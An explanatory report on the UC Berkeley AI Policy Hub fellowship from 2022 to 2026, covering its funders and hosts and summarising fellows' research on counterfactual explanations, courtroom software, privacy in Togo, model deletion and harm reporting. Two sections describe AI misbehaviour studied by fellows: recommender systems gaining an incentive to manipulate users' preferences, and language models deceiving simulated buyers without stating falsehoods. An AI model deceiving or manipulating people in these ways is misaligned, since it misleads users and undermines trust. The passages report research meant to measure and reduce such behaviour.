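# The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub fellowship: its cohorts, their research and the evidence of its influence, 2022 to 2026

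## What the AI Policy Hub is and how it was set up

The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub is a one-year fellowship for graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research on artificial intelligence (AI) bears on public policy. Two research centres launched it in March 2022, and it took three cohorts of six students between that autumn and the spring of 2025. Fellows came from computer science, statistics, information studies, public policy, law and social welfare. One worked on cryptographic ways to verify the provenance of AI systems, and another on safeguards for AI in legal proceedings. The centres wanted the fellows' research to reach the people who write laws, run agencies and build AI products.

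It is hard to establish whether it did, even with a list of papers. Fifteen of the eighteen fellows were doctoral students, who do research anyway, and staff of the two host centres were separately advising governments on AI during the same years.

### Hosts, directors and aims

The AI Policy Hub is part of the AI Security Initiative, a programme on AI risk that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) has run since 2019. CLTC was founded in 2015 and belongs to Berkeley's School of Information. Its partner in the Hub was the CITRIS Policy Lab, the technology-and-society arm of the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), a University of California research institute that spans four campuses. The Policy Lab's work now appears under the name CITRIS Tech Policy.

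CITRIS (2022) announced the partnership on 15 March, before the programme had any students. The organisers planned to start work that spring and bring in the first fellows that autumn, and they did both on schedule.

Each host supplied a co-director. A profile at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Jessica Newman, who led the AI Security Initiative, as co-director (CNAS's *Jessica Newman*). CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*, from 2023, gives the same title to Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of the Policy Lab. According to CITRIS's news archive, the Policy Lab had already run a small fellowship with Taraaz, a technology and human rights organisation, and the first two fellows released white papers in December 2021.

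*Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (CITRIS Policy Lab, 2025) gives the hosts' mission for the Hub as building an interdisciplinary research community that can anticipate and address "policy opportunities for safe and beneficial AI". Their vision is a future in which AI fosters human connection and well-being and does not worsen division, violence or inequity. Neither statement includes a measurable goal, such as a number of briefs delivered to legislators or of graduates in public service.

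At the launch, Nonnecke stressed interdisciplinary work and a wider range of perspectives. The emphasis had moved by March 2026, when CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* opened with "potentially catastrophic risks" that policymakers and industry leaders have struggled to keep up with.

### What fellows received

Fellows got mentoring from faculty and staff, hands-on training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a chance to present at a public symposium, according to the funder's description of its grant, Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023). CITRIS later counted 11 faculty advisers across the three cohorts, and its 2024 annual report, *Shaping Technology Policy*, described the symposium as a yearly event.

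CITRIS announced the launch and each of the three cohorts without mentioning a stipend, weekly hours, selection criteria or the number of applicants. These details are also missing from CLTC's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 and from the funder's grant descriptions. The only duty on record, in CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, is that each student would research a specialised AI topic and develop policy recommendations on it. CITRIS called the fellows "graduate student researchers", which is also a job title for students on the University of California payroll, so a salary seems likely. Applicants presumably learned the terms from a call for applications.

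Readers could easily fill this gap with details of a similarly named Berkeley fellowship, the UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellows programme. The Policy Lab and the Goldman School of Public Policy run that programme for journalists, officials, academics and people from industry, and its terms are public. For 2024–25, CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application* stated that fellows would be unpaid and barred anyone enrolled as a student at any institution. Fellows could live elsewhere, but they had to join a video meeting every two weeks, attend gatherings in autumn and spring, and publish an article or white paper. None of these terms carries over to the Hub, which takes only enrolled Berkeley students. CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy* lists the two programmes separately. Some people do take part in both, such as Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired* and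 a Tech Policy Fellow, who gave the keynote at the Hub's 2025 symposium.

### One funder, two grants

The Future of Life Institute funded the Hub. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, and it is best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Its website has two pages, worded almost identically, about a grant to Berkeley for the Hub. They are dated 5 July and 19 October 2023, so they could look like one grant posted twice.

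The Future of Life Institute made two separate grants to the Hub. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists the first, for $450,000, and its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists the second, for $600,000. The Institute's website also lists the Hub under both *2022 Grants* and *2023 Grants*. The October page gives the amount as $600,000, so the July page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), must record the 2022 award. The July and October dates are when the Institute posted the pages. The first award fell in 2022, which explains why the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) thanked the Institute as a new supporter in its own *2022 Annual Report*. CLTC thanked the Institute again the following year.

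The two grants total $1.05 million. The Institute calls both sums "recommended" amounts and gives no period for either. Any estimate of the cost per fellow would be a guess, because it depends on whether the money covered all three cohorts, how much went to staff and events, and whether CLTC or CITRIS added funds. CITRIS credits only the Institute with supporting the launch.

Only three of the sixteen institutional grants the funder highlights for 2023 were larger than this one. They went to FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center, which do technical AI safety work, and to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. The Hub had a much broader remit than these organizations, which allowed its fellows to study subjects such as social services and courtroom procedure.

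The funder and grantee were also connected through Newman. An undated Stanford HAI profile, *Jessica Cussins Newman*, lists her as both an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a research fellow at CLTC. Nothing on record connects her Institute post to the grants. But the Institute's description of a "prestigious fellowship program" reads like an applicant's own summary and is not an independent judgement of the Hub's quality.

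### From a student's research to a policy decision

Together, the hosts' announcements describe a plan with several steps. The directors pick students from different departments, each with an AI topic to research over the academic year under a faculty adviser. Staff and visiting experts help the students turn findings into recommendations that somebody in office could adopt, a skill doctoral training often leaves out. CITRIS described this in 2023 as "translating scientific research into governance frameworks". The students then present their recommendations through the Hub's contacts and at the symposium. In the last step, a legislator, agency or company acts on them. CITRIS was most confident about this step in *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*, where it expected the 2024–25 cohort to affect "the real-time development of responsible artificial intelligence".

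The hosts have less control at each step. They choose the students, can require a written recommendation and can fill a room for the symposium, but they cannot make a committee take the advice. The fellowship also allows only about eight months between its start in September and the symposium in April, and a peer-reviewed paper or a bill can easily take longer. Any effects of this sort should mostly appear after the fellow has left.

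The Hub can also influence policy more slowly, through its fellows' later careers. The Future of Life Institute paid for "a new generation of AI policy talent", and Nonnecke spoke in 2023 of training future leaders. By that standard, a fellow whose research no official ever reads may still justify the place by joining a regulator five years later and knowing how to read a technical evaluation. A computer scientist who writes an influential brief and then joins an AI company to build products is less clearly a success by that standard, even though the research influenced policy.

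### What would count as an effect

Suppose a law student spends the fellowship year on AI-generated evidence and writes a brief in favour of a disclosure rule. The brief is an output, something the fellow produced. If the student then takes a job with a state court system, that job is a destination. If a rules committee adopts a disclosure requirement and cites the brief, that counts as policy influence, which means a documented trace of the work in a law, standard, agency action, court or company policy. Any of these can happen without the others, so a long list of papers does not show that anyone in government read them, or a job at an agency that the agency changed course.

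Even a well-documented case doesn't show what would have happened without the fellowship. This counterfactual question differs for each kind of result.

The Hub's effect on fellows' output is hard to judge because doctoral students publish anyway. A plain-language policy brief is better evidence of the programme's influence than a machine-learning conference paper that the fellow began a year before joining, since computer science departments seldom ask for policy briefs. A student whom the Hub turned down might also have done much the same project with other funding. In 2022 alone, CLTC gave research grants to 11 student-led groups and funded the Cal Cybersecurity Research Fellowship.

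Fellows' later careers may not show the Hub's influence, because it chose students at a leading university who already cared about policy, and some of them would have found policy jobs without help. The clearest test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but outsiders cannot do this because not even the number of applicants is public.

It is hard to tell whether the Hub influenced a policy decision. Agencies and legislatures hear from many advisers, so they might have made the same decision without the fellow's work. Even if the work did change the decision, the fellow might have done it and sent it to the same officials without the Hub. A citation is evidence that someone used the work, which most policy research lacks, but it doesn't settle either question.

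Other programmes show how much of this a host can put on record. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published the background, main contributions and next steps of each of the twelve people in its three-month fellowship of 2024. That covers what the fellows produced and where they went next, but not what they would have done without the fellowship. At Stanford, the student group in Stanford HAI's *AI Policy Working Group* states a commitment of about ten hours a week, and its projects aim separately at scientific impact, through a paper, and at policy impact. CITRIS was much less specific in its 2026 look back at the Hub. It credited the fellows with having "helped to embed technical defense into national policy" but named no policy, so the claim can't be checked until someone identifies the policy and the fellow.

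### The staff's work on standards

The people who ran the Hub also did work outside it, and the most likely mistake in judging the Hub is to credit it with this work. Much of the work concerned the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how organisations should identify and control the risks of their AI systems. Newman, her CLTC colleague Tony Barrett and others at Berkeley gave NIST input on the framework in 2022. Nonnecke and colleagues had written recommendations for it by November 2021, four months before the Hub existed.

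According to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future*, Newman also published *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to the framework, in 2023. NIST chose it as one of a small number of outside documents for its online resource centre. That year Barrett led a team that wrote a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI systems, the class that includes large language models. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, added the profile to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In both cases a named institution took up a named document, which is evidence of policy influence in the strict sense. CITRIS's announcements about the fellows contain no comparable evidence.

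In both annual reports, CLTC lists the NIST work under the AI Security Initiative and the Hub elsewhere, among efforts to widen participation in cybersecurity in 2022 and to develop "tomorrow's leaders" in 2023. The standards work also had its own funders. In July 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 for the Initiative's work on AI standards, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. It later recommended $713,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, for work on risk-management frameworks, along with a related grant to CLTC.

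Fellows could benefit from sharing an office with people whom NIST consults, and a fellow's name on one of these documents would be a result worth counting. But not all student work at the AI Security Initiative came from the Hub. Ifejesu Ogunleye, who was never a Hub fellow, wrote *AI's Redress Problem*, a 2022 CLTC white paper on remedies for consumers harmed by AI systems, as a graduate researcher at the Initiative.

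## The first cohort, 2022–23

The Hub's first six fellows started in autumn 2022. Five were doctoral students: Alexander Asemota in statistics, Micah Carroll and Angela Jin in electrical engineering and computer sciences, and Zoe Kahn and Cedric Whitney at the School of Information. The sixth, Zhouyan Liu, was taking a master's degree in public policy. CITRIS misprinted Liu's surname as "Lin" when it announced the cohort.

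All six presented their research on 20 April 2023 at the Hub's first symposium, which Nonnecke and Newman moderated. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium* lists two keynote speakers from Berkeley: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was one of Carroll's doctoral advisers, and the law professor Pamela Samuelson. Newman said the Hub had to study AI's present effects broadly and look far enough ahead that policies "are not out of date by the time they are enacted".

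Most of the fellows' papers on these topics came out later. Jin's study of public defenders is the clearest product of the fellowship, because its acknowledgements credit the Hub and its interviews began that winter. Carroll and Kahn were continuing research from before the fellowship. Carroll, Jin and Whitney have held graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation, so they could probably have done much of this research without the Hub. It is unclear whether any legislature, agency or court used the cohort's work, or where Asemota, Jin, Kahn and Liu went next.

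### Asemota: explanations people can act on

When a model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, such as a higher income or a longer job history. The explanation is useful only if the applicant can make that change. Many methods search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and they often suggest impossible ones.

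Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed checking each suggestion against changes that real people have gone through. Their method needs records of the same people at two points in time. It compares the suggested change with the most similar changes in those records and averages the distances. A large average means few or no people have changed in that way.

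They first tried this on hospital records, with a model that predicts acute respiratory failure. A standard method produced ten explanations for each of 229 patients. When the method could alter any feature, 74% of the explanations changed something that had never changed in the records, and about half altered a fixed fact such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients got even one plausible explanation. When the method could alter only vital signs, every explanation was plausible, but it found them for only 120 patients.

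The second test used census-style data on income. For one unmarried Black woman whom the model predicted would earn under $50,000, the standard method's top suggestion was to be white, married and a husband. Asemota and Hooker's version found no workable suggestion for her. Across the dataset, 84% of the standard method's suggestions at that income level changed a trait the researchers treated as fixed, while none of Asemota and Hooker's did. Their result is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset had no records over time and the ones they simulated never changed those traits. A more informative result is that only 53% of their method's suggestions would have flipped the prediction, compared with 93% of the standard method's.

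A rule requiring companies to explain automated decisions may therefore not give people a way to change those decisions. If a model relies on traits that people cannot alter, a whole group may have no realistic way to get a better outcome.

The paper's topic matches the one CLTC's 2022 annual report gives for Asemota's fellowship. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024. It has no acknowledgements, so it doesn't credit the Hub or show when the work began.

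### Carroll: manipulation by recommender systems

Carroll studied systems that choose which posts or videos people see. Companies often train these systems to maximise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. The period over which they measure engagement matters a great deal.

Suppose a user will watch either ten minutes of local news a day or five minutes of angry political videos. But after ten days of the political videos, the user acquires a taste for them and watches twenty minutes a day. A system rewarded for each day separately will show the news, because ten minutes is more than five. Over thirty days, the news brings in 300 minutes, while the political videos bring in 450: 50 in the first ten days and 400 in the next twenty. A system rewarded for the thirty-day total therefore earns more reward by changing what the user wants, even though no designer intended this.

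*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of how a system's decisions affect its surroundings and its reward. The post a system shows today affects the user's state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's reward. A system that maximises the sum of its rewards therefore has an incentive to influence the user. The paper notes the irony that several platforms seemed to be considering long-term rewards, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Short-term rewards are not entirely safe either, because a company that keeps retraining and adjusting its system to raise profits may select for the same long-term effects.

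The paper breaks manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its reward during training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning for that influence, which rules out accidents such as a random choice that happens to mislead someone. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm depends on whether the influence leaves them worse off.

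Carroll and colleagues did not combine these parts into a final definition, because each is hard to pin down. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it. Researchers have no agreed test for intent, and the leading proposals require knowledge of a system's internal workings. Covertness comes closest to being essential. Carroll and colleagues call influence that people know about persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. But it is unclear how much people need to know for the influence not to count as covert.

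To judge harm, researchers must estimate how the user would have changed without the system, since people's tastes and opinions shift anyway. They must also decide what "without the system" means, because a feed in date order, a competitor's recommendations and no platform at all each give a different answer. They also can't treat all influence as harmful, since a program that chooses mathematics exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

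The argument that long-term rewards create this incentive is convincing, but the paper does not show that any deployed recommender manipulates its users. Its closest evidence is that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait. Their systems may have learned to exploit emotion, but there are simpler explanations, such as publishers supplying what people click on. Outsiders can rarely check which explanation is right. Twitter, for example, had released parts of its algorithm but not the trained model. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommended easier audits, action against the incentives to build manipulative systems, and precautions even before manipulation is proven.

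The paper came out as a preprint in March 2023, during the fellowship, and at a conference in Boston that autumn. Its acknowledgements include colleagues and two research groups but not the Hub. Carroll had been working on the problem since at least 2021. His website lists a 2022 paper, with earlier versions from 2021, on estimating and penalising the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences. He returned to the subject in a 2024 paper on AI systems that can influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy.

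Carroll later joined OpenAI. *Micah Carroll*, an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a member of the company's safety team, on leave from his doctorate. His own site, which is probably older, still describes him as a fifth-year student. The job is close to his fellowship research, since his interests at OpenAI include deception by AI systems. Because the job is in industry, any influence he has on company policy will be hard for outsiders to see.

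### Jin: testing software used as evidence

American police and prosecutors use software to match faces, locate gunshots and interpret DNA. Jin worked on how defence lawyers could test it. She had started this work before the fellowship, as a co-author of *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). She and her co-authors proposed a technical version of the legal principle that each side in a trial may challenge the other's evidence. The defence would choose difficult inputs and measure how well the software handled them. They acknowledged that institutional barriers might prevent this, and Jin examined those barriers in her next study.

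For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, the state-funded lawyers for people who can't afford their own. The other four, who worked with public defenders, were technologists, a scientist and a technology law expert. Most interviews lasted about an hour and covered the software people had encountered in their cases, with a focus on facial recognition and probabilistic genotyping. In some interviews, the researchers also showed storyboards of possible ways to test the software, including one based on the 2022 proposal.

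Probabilistic genotyping software analyses DNA mixtures too complex to interpret by hand. It calculates how likely the DNA evidence would be under two competing explanations, for example that the sample came from the defendant and two unknown people, or that it came from three unknown people. Jurors hear the ratio of these two likelihoods, which depends on the explanations the laboratory enters. Interviewees said that laboratories typically ran only the prosecution's. A defender could ask for another run, perhaps with the defendant's brother as a contributor, but some laboratories passed such requests on to the prosecutor, which revealed the defence's strategy.

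The lawyers often did not know that software had played a part, and several believed that police hid their use of facial recognition. Even when they knew, they could have no legal way to challenge it. Police run a photograph through the software, pick a likely match and put that person's picture in a line-up of six. If a witness chooses the picture, that identification becomes the evidence. The software's match counts only as an investigative lead, and defenders can request a hearing on reliability only for evidence the prosecution plans to use at trial. One lawyer had asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative leads, and most had refused.

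Other defenders ran into claims of trade secrecy. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. When a defender came close to mounting a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company sometimes withdrew the evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal. Defenders had a duty to accept whatever was best for their client, but the software then went untested and the next defendant faced the same problem.

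Judges and jurors were a further obstacle. Interviewees said that judges treated the results of genotyping software as if they were as reliable as ordinary DNA matches, and that jurors mistook a very large likelihood ratio for certainty. Defenders needed experts to explain the difference, but many people with the right knowledge worked for the government or the software companies. In one jurisdiction, the courts paid experts only after the case ended.

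The study presents only the defence side's account. Jin and Salehi found participants through a defence lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not interview judges, prosecutors, police or laboratory staff. The study therefore cannot show how common these problems are or how the laboratories would respond. It is stronger evidence of how the obstacles work, because the lawyers described specific procedures that others can check.

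The study calls for independent evaluations of such software before anyone uses it in criminal cases. It also warns that laws covering only software used as "evidence" could miss facial recognition that leads to an arrest but never appears at trial. It cites the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, a bill in Congress, as an example of a definition tied to evidence.

Jin and Salehi presented the paper in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The paper lists the Hub and two National Science Foundation awards as sources of support.

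### Kahn and Liu: research on Togo and China

According to CLTC, Kahn was exploring how machine learning systems can have unexpected effects, including harm to people and society. Her main paper from these years, *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024), fits that description, though nothing in it identifies it as her Hub project. It examines villagers' views on the use of phone records in Togo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had run Novissi, a programme that sent cash to poor people's mobile phones and used machine learning to estimate from phone records who was poor enough to qualify.

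The villagers worried more about their neighbours and relatives seeing such data than about surveillance by governments and companies, the usual concern of privacy scholars. The researchers asked 32 people what information they would want to keep private, and money came up most often. Fourteen said that exposure of their finances could bring shame, nine feared jealousy, which some connected with witchcraft, and six feared losing control of their money, for example to a spouse. Seven volunteered that they would not mind if a distant body such as the government had the same information, and one woman explained that officials did not know her and could not envy her.

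Transferring control of data from companies and governments to communities, as some privacy advocates want, could expose people to the neighbours they feared, for example if a village elder held the phone records. Kahn and colleagues suggested combining local control with strict limits on who in the community can see the data and how long anyone keeps it.

The study may overstate the villagers' trust in the government. Many participants at first thought the researchers worked for Novissi, and the researchers accept that this may have encouraged people to see the government as a source of money. Local officials also helped to recruit participants, and many interviews took place in public, where criticising the government may have been harder. Still, all 13 people who heard hypothetical cases rejected using phone records to force poor people to work or to punish those who did not practise a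 religion.

Kahn's team began pilot interviews by phone in January 2021, before the Hub existed. The 32 privacy interviews took place between February and April 2023, during her fellowship. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2024.

Liu conducted empirical studies of China's technology policy, digital surveillance and privacy. CLTC's report also links to an interview with Liu in *ExecutiveBiz*, a trade publication. Liu's later publications have not yet been traced. This is a significant gap in any assessment of the cohort, because Liu was the only fellow from a professional policy degree and so perhaps the most likely to produce briefs or go into government.

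### Whitney: deleting models built on unlawful data

Whitney worked on algorithmic disgorgement, a penalty that requires a company to delete both unlawfully obtained data and the AI model trained on it. Without this penalty, a company could collect data illegally, train a model, delete the data when caught and keep profiting from the model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, introduced the remedy in 2019. *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (Kaminski, 2025) traces its history by reviewing two law articles, by Daniel Wilf-Townsend and Christina Lee. The first order required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the consumer data it had collected and any algorithms derived from it. Similar orders followed against Everalbum in 2021, Weight Watchers in 2022, Ring and Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and Avast in 2024. The FTC's use of the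 remedy is not evidence of Whitney's influence, because it began three years before his fellowship.

The remedy is practical for regulators because they can order a company to delete a model without putting a monetary value on the harm to privacy, which is hard to do. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main legal powers to recover companies' profits. Kaminski suggests that the commissioners who promoted model deletion may have been developing a replacement for that power.

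Wilf-Townsend objects that the remedy can be far out of proportion to the offence. He describes the FTC's practice as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model built with even a small amount of unlawful data. That data may contribute almost nothing to the value of a large language model. He proposes that courts consider how much of the model's value came from the data, how blameworthy the company was and whether a milder remedy would do. Kaminski replies that measuring this value would bring back the pricing problem that deletion avoids.

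Machine unlearning could be one of those milder remedies. It is meant to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model without retraining from scratch. *Learn to Unlearn* (2023), a survey of the field, describes several approaches. A developer can save copies of the model during training and return to one saved before the data was added, or can estimate how the data changed the model's internal values and reverse those changes. If this worked reliably, a regulator could order a company to remove the unlawful data's influence and let it keep the rest of the model.

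It is hard to show that unlearning has worked. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which nobody should be able to tell the altered model from one that never had the data. Some simple models can meet it. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, compares new cases with stored examples, so deleting the examples is enough. But the paper proves that no deterministic (non-random) method can meet the standard for models whose training involves randomness, as neural network training normally does. Methods based on differential privacy, which add random noise to hide the effect of individual records, can meet it but make the model useless. A regulator that accepts unlearning for a large model may therefore have to settle for a weaker guarantee than deletion gives.

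According to Kaminski, Lee objects that deletion is poorly suited to the way companies build AI systems. One company may collect the data, another train a general model on it, and many others adapt that model for their own products. Deleting the general model could damage all those products while doing little harm to the company that broke the law.

Lee also argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. One punishes unlawful data collection. The other resembles a product recall and removes a system because its use is harming people. She points out that recalls usually start with milder steps, such as warnings and repairs, and she would keep deletion for especially serious cases. Her supply-chain argument is persuasive for general models with many users, but less so for a company that collected the data, trained the model and used it only in its own product.

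A profile of Cedric Whitney by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, mentions his internship at the FTC and describes his work as a fellow on when and how AI systems should be deleted and retrained. He later wrote *Forget Me Not*, an article on machine unlearning in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, with Jevan Hutson and Jay Conrad. Hutson discussed it on a podcast from the University of Washington School of Law. The article continues the subject of Whitney's fellowship, but it is unclear whether it credits the Hub.

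Whitney also won a best paper award in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, for work on how synthetic (artificially generated) data can distort safety and fairness tests. MINT, a research group on AI and ethics, lists him as a research affiliate in an undated profile, *Cedric Whitney*, which describes a dissertation on synthetic data and unlearning. He had continued to work on the questions he studied as a fellow, though the affiliation does not show where he is employed.

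## The second cohort, 2023–24

All six fellows in the Hub's second year were doctoral students. Five, up from two in the first cohort, came from Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences: Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu and Guru Vamsi Policharla. The sixth, Janiya Peters, was at the School of Information. CITRIS still called the Hub "an interdisciplinary center" when it announced them, a description that fit their topics better than their training.

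CITRIS's notice for the 2024 event, *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*, lists six topics but not who presented them. Publications link Abdulhai to deception in AI systems, Dai to collective action for algorithmic accountability, and Policharla to cryptography for AI auditing. Gupta had published on using images to assess damage to buildings, so computer vision for disaster response was almost certainly his topic. The other two topics were safety "meta-principles" for generative AI and creators' resistance to text-to-image generators. CLTC's 2023 annual report describes four of the projects, apparently in alphabetical order of the fellows' names, which would make the safety project Ikeokwu's and leave the project on creators' resistance for Peters. The keynote speakers were the roboticist Ken Goldberg and Niloufar Salehi, who worked with Jin on the study of public defenders.

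Dai's paper on harm reports is the only major paper from this cohort known to credit the Hub. She thanks it for "funding support" in 2023–24, which is the best evidence so far that the fellowship included funding. Policharla had largely finished his main project before the year began. Abdulhai and Dai still gave Berkeley as their affiliation in papers dated October 2025 and June 2026. It is unclear where the other four went, or whether any government, court or company acted on the cohort's work.

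### Abdulhai: measuring deception in conversation

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured what the listener ends up believing, because checking each sentence for errors would miss deception that involves no false statements. For example, if a house has no garage, the seller can answer a question about parking by praising the wide driveway, and the buyer may leave believing there is a garage.

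In their house-sale test, one language model plays the seller and another plays a buyer with no reason to be suspicious. Each of five features may be present in the house or absent. After each of the seller's turns, a model estimates how strongly the buyer believes the house has each feature. The researchers add up the gaps between those beliefs and the truth at the end of the conversation, subtract the starting total, and divide by the number of seller turns.

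Suppose the buyer is undecided at first about whether there is a garage, with a belief of 0.5, and ends at 0.9. There is no garage, so the error has grown by 0.4, or 0.1 a turn if the seller spoke four times. An honest answer would have reduced the error. The researchers call this measure belief misalignment. The measure does not include intent, which Carroll had treated as a separate part of manipulation.

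Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures that judge each statement separately. A fifth measure, from a 2024 paper that Abdulhai wrote with Carroll and others, reached 0.74. It counts any change in the listener's beliefs, including changes towards the truth. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

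The researchers then tested eight models on selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for charity donations and bargaining over items. They report deception in about 26% of turns when the models had not been told to deceive. That figure matches the average for the simplest measure, in which another model labels each turn deceptive or not. Belief misalignment scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they can be used to compare models but do not show what share of statements were deceptive.

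Companies usually train a raw language model further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. The effect of this training on honesty depended on the task, although it should make a model more honest. For the smaller of two Llama models, belief misalignment in nutrition advice fell from 0.44 to 0.13. For the larger one, it rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale. Abdulhai and her colleagues suggest that the raw model may have been too poor at selling for deception to help it.

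To reduce deception, they trained the smaller Llama model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The model played the seller through whole conversations, and in the most successful version the score depended only on keeping belief misalignment low. That version's belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained model, a reduction of 77.6%. Telling a model to be truthful was much less reliable, with the larger Llama model's belief misalignment at 0.75 under that instruction.

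With the improvement, the score for success at the sales task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a drop that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as not significant. A simpler method, training on a filtered set of example conversations, reached 0.25 on belief misalignment and kept the task score at 0.52, so a company that wanted sales would probably choose it. The experiment covered one small model and one task, and the researchers tested the model with the same measure they had trained it on. The model may have learned to score well on the simulated buyer's belief estimates without becoming more honest with people.

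The acknowledgements in the 2025 paper list the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's science department and the National Science Foundation, but not the Hub. The 2024 paper shows that Abdulhai was working on deception by the fellowship year at the latest. Carroll had been a fellow the year before, but he and Abdulhai were in the same department and may well have met there. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the 2025 paper, also works at the UK AI Security Institute, so the research has a direct route to a government body that tests AI models.

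### Dai: pooling reports of harm

Someone who is turned down for a loan usually cannot tell whether the lender treats a whole group unfairly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a public body or nonprofit could find out by collecting complaints. The organization would not need the lender's cooperation for each case, but it would need to know what share of all applicants belongs to each group.

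Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants but files 17.5% of complaints, or 1.75 times its share. Its members may suffer more harm, or they may just be more likely to complain when harmed. The researchers assume a limit on how much more likely. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case of harm as the average, its true rate of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

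Complaints arrive one at a time, and the staff would want to notice a problem early. But checking after every complaint and checking many groups both make false alarms more likely. One of the paper's tests solves this with an imaginary gambler for each group, who starts with $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to profit only if the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, so large winnings are evidence of a problem.

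With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the alarm sounds when a gambler reaches $290. In a game with no expected profit, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 290 is at most 1 in 290, so the chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is at most 10%.

Dai and her co-authors tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. When they looked for groups reporting at more than twice the expected rate, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

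That is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that early case studies would have pointed officials to myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine, because the government published figures by age and by sex but not by both together.

Mortgages were a harder test. In 2021, journalists at *The Markup* had found racial disparities in 2019 loan approvals, even among applicants with healthy levels of debt. Dai and her colleagues used 183,000 applications that three large lenders had rejected, and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They had no complaints to work with, so they simulated three scenarios: applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, everyone complained, or those with the worst finances complained most.

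The betting test needed between 403 and 638 complaints on average, depending on the version, to flag a group as over-represented by a factor of more than 1.2. The first group it flagged did have a higher rate of unjustified rejection, about 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. Raising the factor to 1.8 increased the number of complaints needed to between about 4,600 and 16,400.

The mortgage results are better than the theory guarantees. When every rejected applicant complained, one group filed 2.3 times as many complaints per unjustified rejection as the average, because many of its members had poor finances. With a factor of 1.2, the theory then guarantees only that the group's risk is at least about half the average (1.2 ÷ 2.3), which is not evidence of discrimination. The method flagged the right groups in this dataset, but staff with only the complaints could not have confirmed that. A flag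 is therefore a good reason to investigate a lender, but weak proof of discrimination on its own.

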